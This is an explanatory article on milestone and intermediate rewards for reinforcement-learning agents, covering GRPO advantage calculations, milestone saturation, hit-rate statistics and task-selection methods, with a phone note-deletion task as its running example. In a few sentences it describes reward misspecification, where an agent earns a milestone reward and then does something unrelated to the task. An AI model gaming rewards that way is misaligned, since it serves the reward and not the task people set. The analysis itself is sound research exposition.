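# Milestone rewards that are revised as a reinforcement learning agent improves

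## What are milestone rewards, and why do agents with sparse rewards need them?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical scores called rewards for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to increase them. In many tasks worth automating, the natural reward comes only at the end, when a check can establish whether the job is done. Such a reward is called sparse, and an agent that relies on it may act for a long time, fail, and have almost nothing to learn from. A milestone reward is an extra reward for reaching an intermediate checkpoint. The checkpoints that help an agent often change as it improves, so researchers have looked for ways to revise them during training.

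### A phone agent that deletes a note

Take an agent that operates a phone by looking at the screen and tapping, and give it the instruction to delete a particular note. The job has four stages: open the notes app, find the note, select it, confirm the deletion. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, followed a note-deletion task with four milestones through training as a case study. (A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the arrangement of buttons and menus that such an agent works through.)

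The state is the full condition of the phone at one moment, including files and app settings that never appear on the screen. The agent sees only part of it. Zheng and colleagues give their agent the instruction, the current screenshot and a history of what it has done so far. An action is one operation, such as a tap, a swipe or typed text. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training changes it. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which turns the history into probabilities for the next action. A rollout, or trajectory, is a record of one attempt from start to end. Zheng and colleagues limit each rollout to 20 steps.

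The return is the total reward from some point in the rollout onwards. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the agent receives a reward of 1 for deleting the note with its twelfth action, the return from the first action is 0.95^11, or about 0.57, when γ = 0.95. When γ = 1, there is no discount, so the return from the first action is 1, the same as from the last.

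### Why early successes are so rare

Suppose an untrained agent passes each of four stages with probability 0.3, given that it passed the earlier ones. It then completes the whole task with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or 0.81%. Training algorithms often collect rollouts in groups, and a group of eight has a 1 − 0.9919⁸, or about 6%, chance of including at least one success. Success at the earlier stages is much easier to observe. The hit rate in the table is the share of rollouts that reach a given milestone.

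| Milestone | Hit rate | Chance that a group of eight contains at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| App opened | 30% | 94% |
| Note found | 9% | 53% |
| Note selected | 2.7% | 20% |
| Deletion confirmed | 0.81% | 6% |

Multiplying the chances of passing each stage also hides progress. An agent that learns to open the app every time has mastered one of the four stages, but its success rate rises only from 0.81% to 2.7%, and most groups of eight attempts still contain no success. If it instead doubles its chances at all four stages, from 0.3 to 0.6, its success rate rises sixteenfold, to about 13%. The outcome is therefore least informative when the agent has the most to learn. The 0.3 is only an illustration. Real phone agents start from language models that can already finish some tasks, and the problem is worst in long tasks.

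Sparse rewards create two problems. The first is exploration, because the agent has never seen a success and, at a success rate of 0.81%, needs about 123 attempts on average to reach one. The second is credit assignment, which remains a problem even when the agent succeeds. A rollout might delete the note after opening the calendar by mistake, going back, and scrolling past the right note twice. The reward of 1 does not distinguish the useful taps from the wasted ones. Another rollout might complete three stages perfectly and then press "Cancel", and it would get the same reward of 0 as a rollout that never finds the app.

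Researchers tend to address these two problems separately. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) distinguishes methods that redistribute the outcome signal from related work on exploration and reward shaping. For example, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) redistributes the signal by mixing credit for the whole rollout with credit for single steps, in proportions that vary from one decision to the next. But if every attempt has failed and the outcome reward is always zero, there is no signal to redistribute. Milestone rewards can help with both problems, since they supply a signal before the first success and attach it to a particular moment in the rollout.

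### Outcome, process and milestone rewards

An outcome reward is given only at the end, based on whether the task succeeded. For the note task, a short program can check the phone's storage and return 1 if the file is gone. This reward measures success accurately but is very infrequent.

A process reward scores individual steps, and the score usually comes from a model. In the version that Zheng and colleagues built for comparison, GPT-4o receives the goal, the action and the screenshots before and after it, and answers yes or no to whether the step helped. This gives the agent a signal at every step, but the signal is only as reliable as the model's judgments. A tap can be valid without bringing the agent closer to the goal, and an agent rewarded for plausible-looking taps may learn to keep making them. Judging every step also slows training, with an epoch taking 388 seconds on average,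 compared with 167 with outcome reward.

Milestone rewards sit between the two. The agent earns a reward when the app opens and another when it finds the note, but nothing in between. A program can often verify these events from the state of the phone, which leaves less scope for a judge's mistakes. However, the list of milestones can itself be flawed. Opening the notes app is a safe milestone because the agent can't delete a note through the app without opening it. But if "scroll down the list" is a milestone, an agent that uses the search bar will lose that reward even though it works faster. Zheng and colleagues have a language model rewrite the list of milestones when a better route appears. Even frequent milestone rewards can fail to reflect the task. A reward is misspecified if the agent can increase it through behaviour that doesn't serve the task, such as opening the app to earn the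 reward and then doing something unrelated.

### Three test environments

Most of the language-model experiments on milestones use one or more of the same three environments.

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) provides 116 tasks across 20 apps on an emulated Android phone. The names, dates and texts in a task change each time it is run, and a program checks success by inspecting the device's state. One of the apps is Markor, the note-taking app in which Zheng and colleagues' agent deletes its note.

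*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents household chores as a text game, with 3,553 training tasks of six types. The agent has to find an object, usually do something to it, such as heating, cleaning or cooling it, and put it in the right place.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. The agent searches, compares and buys, but it receives a reward only when it buys. The reward is between 0 and 1, depending on how well the product's type, attributes, options and price match the instruction.

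A graded reward like WebShop's is still an outcome reward. It gives a nearly correct purchase more credit than a poor one, but it comes at the end and measures what the agent bought, regardless of the steps it took. AndroidWorld also has a few tasks with graded outcome rewards. In one, the agent must create a note and send it in a text message, and each part earns half the reward.

When AndroidWorld was first released, the best agent completed 30.6% of tasks and people completed 80.0%. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports a score of 82.6%. Comparing scores across papers is risky, though. The developer of an agent called FinalRun published a score of 97.4%, but *AndroidFlux* (2026) re-measured it at 71.6%. The comparisons that matter for milestones are within a single paper, where one team trains the same model with different rewards.

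Zheng and colleagues' baselines show no clear winner between process reward, which is more frequent, and outcome reward, which is more faithful. With a model of 3 billion parameters, AndroidWorld success rose from 18.1% before training to 26.7% with outcome reward and 27.5% with process reward, a difference of one task out of 116. With 7 billion parameters, it rose from 32.8% to 39.7% with outcome reward and 36.2% with process reward, a difference of four tasks. On the hardest tasks, the larger model's success fell from 14.3% to 9.5% after training with outcome reward, which Zheng and colleagues take to imply that sparse signals can damage what a model already knows. But those percentages are consistent with three and two successes out of 21 tasks, too few to support that conclusion. The same model also fell from 57.6% to 51.1% on MobileMiniWoB++, a set of 92 small interface tasks outside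 the training environment. This is somewhat better evidence, although the model improved slightly there with process reward.

### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

Whether an agent learns anything from a reward depends on how the training algorithm uses it. Much of the recent work on language-model agents uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Earlier methods used a second network, the value model, which was typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO drops the value model and compares attempts with each other.

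The current policy first makes a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets a reward, $R_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the group-relative advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

With outcome reward, every token the model produced in attempt $i$ receives the same advantage. The update makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities, and the original version also has a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model.

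Suppose eight rollouts try to delete the note and one succeeds, so the rewards are seven 0s and one 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure has about −0.38. If four had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. A rare success therefore gets a stronger push, which is sensible, but this requires at least one rollout to succeed.

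If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations commonly add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The group's rewards then contribute nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight succeed, since every reward equals the mean of 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as depending entirely on how an attempt compares with its peers.

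In the note example, about 94% of early groups are useless in this way. One remedy is to discard them. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for mathematical reasoning, keeps sampling until it has filled its batch with groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Adding this filter to the system's other changes raised its score on a competition mathematics test from 42 to 50. Filtering works well when mixed groups are reasonably common, but at a success rate of 0.81%, finding one takes about 16 groups, or 127 rollouts, and the filter doesn't make the next one easier to find.

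Milestones can give the rollouts in a group different rewards even when all of them fail. Suppose none of the eight rollouts deletes the note, but two open the app and get no further, and one opens the app and finds the note. With outcome reward, all eight advantages are 0. If each milestone earns 0.25, five rollouts get a reward of 0, two get 0.25 and one gets 0.5. The advantages are then about −0.71 for the rollouts that reached no milestone, +0.71 for those that only opened the app and +2.12 for the one that found the note.

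The size of the milestone reward doesn't affect the advantages in this calculation. They would be the same at a hundredth of a point per milestone, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. In groups without a success, the milestones alone determine the advantages, so a designer who sets a small milestone reward as a precaution limits its influence only in groups where the outcomes also differ.

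Adding up milestones into one total per rollout also doesn't solve credit assignment, because all the tokens in the rollout still share one advantage. The calculation has to account for when each reward arrives. *DeepSeekMath* has a variant for process rewards in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised step rewards still to come, so a reward for finding the note doesn't count towards the taps that follow it.

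In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on ALFWorld with GRPO. The share of samples with an advantage near zero started close to 100% and was still around 55% after 150 iterations. Between 39% and 47% of rollouts completed at least one milestone but failed the task, and they received the same zero reward as rollouts that completed none. Full successes stayed below 27%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own training curve, where GRPO reaches 60% success by iteration 120, so the exact shares deserve some caution. Credit assignment was also inconsistent. At the worst point, more than 40% of actions taken in identical states had a positive advantage in one rollout and a negative one in another. Some of this conflict is unavoidable because a good early move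 will sometimes precede a failure, and over enough rollouts the average should still favour that move. But the conflict slows learning, especially on longer tasks. The trained agent completed 76.7% of short tasks and 53.5% of long ones.

Their method, BEACON, cuts each rollout at its milestones, rewards the completed segments, and compares each segment only with those of other rollouts that got equally far. Success on the long tasks rose to 92.9%. Over all ALFWorld tasks, real milestones gave 91.4% success, while checkpoints at random positions gave 74.2%, barely above GRPO's 72.8%. When the researchers kept the milestone comparisons but removed the comparison of final outcomes, success fell to 23.4%. Their explanation is that the agent can learn moves that reach a milestone but spoil the rest of the task. On WebShop, where milestones lie closer to the goal, the same change left success at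 67.9%, still above GRPO.

All these gains depend on rollouts differing in which milestones they reach. Once the agent opens the notes app in every rollout, all eight rewards include the same quarter point. This raises the mean by a quarter and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so every advantage is the same as it would be without that milestone. The milestone is then saturated, meaning that the agent still earns the reward but learns nothing from it.

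## How do success counts show that a milestone has stopped teaching?

Saturation is one of four ways a milestone can stop helping. A milestone can also be too hard for the agent to reach, describe a route the agent no longer takes, or lead the agent away from the task. Each failure produces a different pattern in two counts that every training run already provides: how many rollouts reach the milestone and how many complete the task.

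### Four patterns in the counts

Suppose the designer of the note-deletion agent compares 100 rollouts from early in training with 100 from later. The counts below are illustrative, and each row is a separate training run.

| Failure | Milestone | Hits per 100, early → late | Tasks completed per 100, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | Note selected | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Saturated | App opened | 30 → 100 | 1 → 40 |
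| Bypassed | List scrolled down | 60 → 5 | 20 → 70 |
| Misleading | Note opened | 20 → 90 | 10 → 10 |

The milestone "note selected" is out of reach if selecting a note takes a long press and the agent has never tried one. Every rollout misses the milestone, so it gives no rollout an advantage. A faulty check would also produce zeros, but the success count for the whole task helps tell the two cases apart. If the agent is deleting notes while "note selected" stays at zero, either the check doesn't detect the selection or the agent can delete notes without selecting them.

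"App opened" is saturated once every rollout earns it. The designer can leave it in place because it does no harm and would become useful again if the agent began to forget how to open the app. But if the agent can't reach the remaining milestones, it has no reward to learn from between opening the app and deleting the note.

Once the agent discovers the search bar, it can skip the milestone "list scrolled down." It then reaches that milestone less often while succeeding at the task more often, which shows that the agent has improved and the milestone is out of date.

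The milestone "Note opened" is misleading if tapping a note opens it for editing and the delete button appears only after a long press. The tap earns a reward immediately, so the agent learns to tap and then gets stuck in the editor.

This last pattern is the hardest to interpret, since rising hits with flat task success can also be a sign of healthy early progress. The agent that learned to open the app every time raised its success rate only from 0.81% to 2.7%, and 100 rollouts are too few to detect such a change reliably. It helps to compare the rollouts that reached the milestone with those that missed it. Suppose 2 of the 90 late rollouts that opened the note went on to delete it, while 8 of the 10 that didn't open it deleted it. Then the milestone is probably hindering the task. With "app opened", by contrast, all the successes come from rollouts that reached it. Some methods also use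 this difference in success rates to choose subgoals. The difference is only a correlation, though, since a rollout might both reach a milestone and succeed because the note happened to be at the top of the list.

### How often a milestone separates the rollouts

Let X be 1 if a rollout reaches the milestone and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the true hit rate. The mean of X is p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the mean of X² is also p. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

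$$\text{Var}(X) = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5.

GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so what matters in practice is whether the group contains both hits and misses. All G rollouts reach the milestone with probability p^G, and all miss it with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

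| Hit rate | Variance | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 8% | 28% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.0475 | 34% | 81% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 57% | 97% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The formulas are symmetric, so a milestone that 95% of rollouts reach separates the rollouts in a group as often as one that 5% reach. The two cases still call for different responses, because at 95% the agent has little left to learn about that step, while at 5% it has almost everything to learn but rarely gets the chance.

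Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they change the policy. Koyluoglu (2026) proved in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* that for yes-or-no rewards, the sum of the absolute advantages in a group is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. With one hit in eight, as in the earlier example, the advantages are +2.65 for the hit and −0.38 for each miss, and their absolute values sum to 5.3. With four hits in eight, the sum is 8. So a group with a single hit has about two thirds of the largest possible effect, and the main loss of effect comes from groups with no hits.

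All this applies to the hit rate on a single task. An average over tasks can look healthy even when the milestone teaches almost nothing. If the agent always opens the notes app and never finds the calendar, "app opened" averages a 50% hit rate across the two kinds of task but never produces a mixed group. In Koyluoglu's experiments with maths problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved the problems it met in training 39% of the time on average. If every problem had that success rate, 98% of groups of eight would be mixed. Only 52% were, because many problems were far too hard or far too easy. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 34% of the pool and solved all eight on 17%.

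For the same reason, larger groups help less than the table suggests. The share of groups in which every attempt earned the same reward was 62% with four attempts per problem, 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Each doubling of group size reduced that share by only about a fifth.

### How many rollouts a judgment needs

A milestone with no hits in a group of eight looks out of reach, but the evidence is weak. If the true hit rate is p, eight misses in a row have probability (1 − p)⁸. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence bound:

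$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31$$

If none of the eight rollouts in a group reaches the milestone, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%, and at that rate about 95% of groups would be mixed. The milestone might be close to ideal and the group just unlucky. With no hits in 100 rollouts, the same calculation gives a bound of about 3%, which can be approximated as 3 divided by the number of rollouts. Even at 3%, roughly one in five groups of eight would be mixed.

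Even if all eight rollouts in a group reach a milestone, its true hit rate could be as low as 69%, so one perfect group doesn't show that the milestone is saturated.

A designer who tracks many milestones at once will routinely see false alarms. Four milestones on each of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks make 464 counts to follow. Even if every milestone had a true hit rate of 31%, about 23 of them would show no hits in their next group of eight attempts.

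Collecting more rollouts takes time. Zheng and colleagues sample four tasks in each iteration and collect eight rollouts of each. If they drew evenly from 116 tasks, each task would come up about once every 29 iterations, and collecting 100 rollouts of a single task would take more than 360 iterations. By then, the agent would be very different from the one that produced the first rollouts.

A convenient way to record both an estimate and its uncertainty is the Beta distribution, which assigns a plausibility to every possible hit rate between 0 and 1. It has two parameters that behave like counts of hits and misses. If all rates are equally plausible at the start, the distribution is Beta(1, 1). After h hits and m misses it becomes

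$$\text{Beta}(1 + h,\; 1 + m), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{1+h}{2+h+m}$$

This updated distribution is the posterior. After no hits in eight, it has a mean of 10% and puts 95% of its weight below 28%. After no hits in 100, the mean is 1% and the limit is 2.9%. These limits are close to the confidence bounds above, but the posterior also gives a usable nonzero estimate.

*Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the uncertainty with 6 successes in 10, 60 in 100 and 600 in 1,000. The observed rate is 60% each time, but the posterior's standard deviation shrinks from about 14 percentage points to 5 and then to 1.5.

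The uncertainty affects which milestone or task is worth more rollouts. A milestone that no rollout has attempted and one with 50 hits in 100 both have an estimated hit rate of 50%, but the untried one might turn out to be trivial or impossible. Averaging the mixed-group formula over each posterior gives a 78% chance of a mixed group of eight for the untried milestone and 99% for the other. *ThinkPrior* (2026), a method for selecting training tasks, ranks tasks by this average, so a task with a well-established success rate ranks above an uncertain one with the same mean. A designer who also wants to learn about the uncertain tasks has to try some of them despite their lower rank.

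### When the counts come from an older policy

More data helps only if it describes the current agent. Suppose the agent opened the notes app in 30 of its first 100 rollouts, then mastered this step and has opened the app in all 40 rollouts since. The pooled count is 70 hits in 140, or 50%. According to the formulas, that is the most informative hit rate a milestone can have, even though this milestone is saturated.

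A sliding window avoids this by counting only the most recent rollouts. A window of 40 would contain 40 hits, which puts the true rate above 93% with 95% confidence. A window of eight reacts after a single group but shows only that the rate is above 69%. Short windows also miss rare successes. If the agent reaches a milestone 1% of the time, a window of 40 contains no hits about two thirds of the time, and the milestone looks impossible. For an agent trained on many tasks, the last 40 rollouts of one task may not be recent. If each task gets one group of eight rollouts every 29 iterations, they stretch back about 145 iterations.

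Old counts can instead fade gradually. In MoPPS, a method for choosing training tasks, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, keep a Beta posterior for each task and discount the previous counts whenever a new group arrives. If s of k attempts succeed, the new parameters are

$$\alpha' = \lambda\alpha + (1-\lambda)\alpha_0 + s, \qquad \beta' = \lambda\beta + (1-\lambda)\beta_0 + (k - s)$$

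where α₀ and β₀ are the starting values, usually 1. With λ = 1, the method forgets nothing. With λ = 0, it uses only the latest group. At λ = 0.5 and eight attempts per group, the accumulated evidence never exceeds the equivalent of 16 attempts, however long training lasts.

Qu and colleagues tested all three settings on Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Both extremes did worse than λ = 0.5: forgetting nothing significantly reduced performance, and using only the latest group made the estimates unstable. On the MATH problem set, where success rates changed more slowly, λ = 1 worked well. The right amount of forgetting therefore depends on how fast the policy is changing, which a designer rarely knows beforehand.

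The paper also proves a bound on the estimation error, but the bound is too loose to be useful here. With eight attempts per group, 95% confidence and λ = 0.5, it settles at a value above 1, and two success rates can never differ by more than 1. The paper's experiments provide better evidence, since the rank correlation between predicted and observed success rates stayed above 0.5 and generally improved during training.

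MoPPS updates a task's counts only when it selects the task. If it wrongly estimates that a task is too hard and stops selecting it, the old counts stay in place while the agent improves. Koyluoglu's method avoids this by making an estimate slightly less certain at every step without new data, until it is uncertain enough for the method to select the task again.

Another approach keeps the old rollouts and corrects for their age. *DARE* (2026) weights each stored attempt by how likely the current policy would be to produce it, and notes that a plain failure rate over past attempts ignores the shift between policies. This is attractive for short answers, but for an agent's 20-step rollout the weight is a product of probability ratios over every token, so a few rollouts can easily dominate the estimate.

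A task that has stopped teaching the agent can become useful again later in training. According to Koyluoglu's review of earlier work, MobileRL, a training method for phone agents, makes a task less likely to appear after two consecutive epochs without success and removes it after three more. But in a study of search agents, about 20% of the queries went from equal rewards to mixed ones during training. Permanently removing tasks or milestones after a run of zeros would discard some that would later have produced mixed rewards.

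### Hit counts on the note-deletion task

The case study by Zheng and colleagues gives the most direct evidence of how hit counts change when milestones are revised. They trained one phone agent with a fixed list of milestones and another with a list that a language model revised during training. They plotted how often the agents reached each of the four milestones in one AndroidWorld task, MarkorDeleteNote.

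With the fixed list, the agent reached the first two milestones far more often than the last two. With the revised list, the agent kept reaching all four, even late in training. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent with the fixed list had drifted away from the route its list described and bypassed the later milestones, so its rewards ran out halfway through the task.

The way the system detects hits makes this explanation plausible. It compares each action only with the next milestone on the list and moves on only after a match. If the agent no longer performs the third step as written, it can't get credit for the fourth, even if it deletes the note. A single outdated milestone can therefore block credit for all the later ones.

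But the same pattern would appear if the agent with the fixed list couldn't get past the second stage to reach the later milestones, in which case the fixed list might not be the cause. The success rate on this task would separate the two explanations, because regularly deleting notes would mean the agent had found another route, while failing to do so would mean it was stuck. The case study plots only the milestone hits.

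The higher counts under revision also result partly from the way the list is revised. The language model rewrites it using the agent's own successful rollouts, so the list describes things that the agent does. Four trivial steps that every rollout performs would get even higher counts and teach the agent nothing. A high count shows only that a milestone is reachable. Whether the milestone is useful depends on how often the groups are mixed and whether reaching it makes success more likely.

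The counts also contain some noise. A hit means that a sentence-comparison model rated the description of an action as similar enough to the milestone. This method was right on 81.3% of 500 human-labelled pairs, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. Checking the milestones in order probably prevents some of these errors during training.

A single task can show that a fixed list may stop matching an agent's behaviour, but not how often this happens in the other 115 tasks or how much it reduces success. MarkorDeleteNote also has a short, rigid sequence of steps. In tasks with several equally good routes, agents might bypass milestones more often, or any single list might fail.

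Zheng and colleagues report one figure for the whole set of tasks, the share that had any milestones. It reached 83.8% by epoch 100, 89.7% by epoch 200 and 92.7% by the end of training. Their system writes the first list of milestones for a task from a successful rollout, so this figure is the share of tasks that the agent had completed at least once. It can never fall, because a list stays in memory once it exists, and it doesn't measure how good the milestones are.

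The agent never completed the remaining 7.3% of tasks. An intermediate reward would have been most valuable on these tasks, but they had no milestones. A method that learns milestones from successes can make a rare success more frequent, but it does not help produce the first one.

### Discarding groups with equal rewards

*DAPO* calls its filter dynamic sampling. The filter replaces groups whose rewards are all equal. Without it, the share of problems that the model always solves keeps rising during training, so fewer groups contribute to each update and the updates become noisier. The filter keeps the number of contributing groups constant.

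It also follows the current policy exactly, since it uses rewards that the policy has just earned. But the system has to generate a group before it can detect that the group is useless. *DAPO* reports that overall training time hardly increased, because the time per step depends mainly on the longest answers and the model needed fewer steps. The slowdown was larger in *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a project that trains a model to judge image quality, where 15.75% of groups had equal rewards. Replacing them took 1.87 times as many attempts and about 40% more time per epoch. The correlation with the reference quality scores improved by less than 0.01, and the researchers went back to plain GRPO.

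Training curves can hide this expense. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the "steps" in such comparisons usually count updates, while the number of sampling rounds can be several times higher, for example five. It also calculates the cost of continuing to attempt one task until there is at least one success and one failure, which takes

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

attempts on average. That is 3 attempts when p = 0.5, about 10 when p = 0.1 and about 100 when p = 0.01. (*DAPO* moves on to another problem after an unsuccessful group, so this isn't quite its cost, but the pattern is similar.)

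Some critics also object to filtering's effect on learning. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, calculated that on hard problems, filtering raises the average penalty for wrong answers more than the average credit for right ones. With eight attempts and a 10% success rate, the average penalty is multiplied by 1.92, while the average credit is essentially unchanged (a factor of 1.00). They conclude that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen and neglects the rare right ones.

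The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the total push towards right answers equals the total push away from wrong ones, with or without the filter. The average penalty rises only because the filter removes wrong answers that had no penalty. The proposed remedy still worked. Doubling the advantage of right answers in groups where fewer than half the attempts succeeded gave an average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks about 5% above that of the best alternative. Giving extra weight to rare successes may help regardless of what the filter does.

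*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that once accuracy peaked around step 75, filtering hindered further improvement. According to the paper, this may be because the filter removes the correct answers and leaves only worse ones to compare. That can't happen in *DAPO*, which drops whole groups, so the result may reflect a different implementation.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) mentions that a trainer can score each attempt against a fixed reference, so that a group with equal rewards still changes the policy and need not be discarded. For a saturated milestone, this would keep reinforcing a step that the agent already performs every time.

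### Predicting which tasks will teach

Predicting the outcome before generating any attempts would save computation. A simple rule can do this by counting how often a task has recently failed to teach the agent anything. GRESO, as Koyluoglu describes it, becomes more likely to skip a task the more times in a row its attempts have all earned the same reward. *Selective Rollout* (2026) contrasts this with the filter in *DAPO*, which is exact but acts only after the attempts have finished.

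MoPPS uses its Beta posteriors for the same purpose. For each candidate task, it draws a random success rate from the posterior, and it trains on the tasks whose draws lie closest to 50%. (Other methods aim for goals of intermediate difficulty or for those on which the agent is improving fastest.) The random draw, known as Thompson sampling, occasionally gives uncertain tasks a chance. Qu and colleagues compared the method with random selection and with dynamic sampling:

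| Training tasks and model | Random selection | Dynamic sampling | MoPPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1.5 billion parameters | 48.6% with 737,000 attempts | 52.0% with 2,933,000 | 51.8% with 737,000 |
| Countdown, 3 billion | 69.9% with 246,000 | 75.0% with 1,141,000 | 74.5% with 246,000 |
| Geometry, 3 billion | 40.7% with 492,000 | 44.3% with 1,262,000 | 45.2% with 492,000 |

MoPPS matched or nearly matched dynamic sampling with about a quarter as many attempts on MATH, 22% as many on Countdown and 39% as many on geometry. A version that measured every task once before training and never revised its estimates did well early on but fell behind as those estimates went out of date.

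The main objection to separate success counts is that most tasks don't come up often enough for them to work. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) also criticises them for sharing no information between tasks and for lagging behind the policy. In Koyluoglu's runs of 250 steps on 37,970 maths problems, the average problem came up between 0.03 and 0.21 times, so a separate count per problem would have stayed almost empty. His method therefore sorts the problems into nine bins, by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right, and tracks one estimate for each bin. A designer of milestones could similarly pool the counts for "notes app opened" over all tasks that use the notes app, provided the agent finds the step about equally easy in each.

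Koyluoglu ran an unusually thorough test of this method, with 168 training runs in ten configurations and a separately tuned learning rate for each. The best accuracy was 42.9%, against 41.6% with random selection and 37.5% before training. In one configuration, dynamic sampling reached 42.5% and this method 42.3%, but dynamic sampling generated 2.1 times as many attempts. On programming problems, the method matched random selection's best result with 63% of the attempts.

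These savings don't include the attempts needed to set up the bins. Eight attempts at every problem in the pool come to 303,760, about 19 times the 16,000 in the training run that uses the bins. Koyluoglu acknowledges this and notes that later runs on the same pool can reuse the results. For a single run with a new model, dynamic sampling would take far less compute.

The experiments also cast doubt on the usual explanation of why selection helps. Across the ten configurations, the method removed between 55% and 96% of the groups with equal rewards, but this share did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points in the configuration where the method removed the most, and fell by 1.4 points in one where it removed 55%. The gain was larger when the problems within a step varied more in difficulty, but deliberately increasing that variety helped much less than expected.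 So groups with mixed rewards are necessary for learning with GRPO, but a higher share of them does not guarantee a better agent.

Selection also did little for the hardest problems. The trained models solved problems of medium difficulty more consistently, but they didn't solve a wider range of problems than models trained with random selection. The method almost never chose problems from the bin that the untrained model had always failed, which held a third of the pool. Skipping those problems is reasonable while they yield no signal, but it doesn't help the model learn to solve them. In the one configuration where Koyluoglu compared static selection with continually updated selection, the static version, which fixes the bin weights before training, achieved about two thirds of the gain over random selection. Continual updating can therefore account for at most the remaining third there.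 The size of the gain is also uncertain, since it fell from 2.0 points to 0.5 when he doubled the rank of the adapter, the small set of extra weights that training adjusts.

These methods all track a single success rate for each task or bin, and milestones complicate this by giving partial credit. Koyluoglu faced this problem when training an agent to write financial research reports, which a language model scores by the share of written criteria they meet. Rewards were all equal in only 1.1% of groups, so almost every group looked informative, and the spread of total scores was similar for most questions. Koyluoglu's method matched random selection's final score using 45% of the rollouts, but each method was run only once, and the agent didn't improve with further training.

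A total score can hide which milestones the agent can still learn from. In the note-deletion task, the milestones come in a fixed order, so two hits always mean that the agent opened the app and found the note. But if the agent has to create a note and send a message in either order, one rollout may only create the note and another may only send the message. Their totals are equal even though they differ on both milestones. Koyluoglu suggests measuring how much each criterion's score varies across the rollouts, and then averaging. For milestones, this means keeping a separate hit count for each milestone on each task, which brings small-sample problems.

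## How can subgoals be found without a person naming them?

A designer can count hits only for milestones that someone has already listed. Writing that list takes a minute for a task like deleting a note, but it takes considerable effort for ALFWorld's thousands of training tasks, and the person may still choose the wrong milestones. Several methods derive milestones from data instead, using either the paths an agent has taken or recordings of someone doing the task.

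### Doorways between rooms

The classic test is a grid of squares that a wall divides into two rooms, with one doorway between them. The agent starts in the left room, moves one square at a time and earns a reward only at a goal in the right room. Suppose each room has 7 × 7 squares, so the agent can occupy 99 squares, including the doorway. Every route to the goal passes through the doorway, which is therefore a bottleneck, a small set of states that the agent must cross to reach a larger region. The agent has no map, so it can't spot the bottleneck immediately the way a person with a map could.

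McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, compared successful paths with failed ones. Diverse density is high for a state that every successful path comes close to and every failed path stays away from:

$$DD(v) \propto \prod_{i \in \text{successes}} \Big[1 - \prod_j \big(1 - k(s_{ij}, v)\big)\Big] \; \prod_{i \in \text{failures}} \prod_j \big(1 - k(s_{ij}, v)\big)$$

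Here $s_{ij}$ is the j-th state on path i, and k measures closeness: it is 1 when the two states are the same and falls towards 0 with distance. In the two-room grid, a path that runs out of time in the left room is a failure. The doorway lies on every successful path and few failed ones, while a square in the middle of the left room lies on many of both. The algorithm recomputes the scores as paths come in and accepts a state as a subgoal once it has been a peak often enough. It has to exclude the goal, which is also on every successful path. The agent then learns an option, a separate small policy for reaching the doorway that it can choose as if it were a single action.

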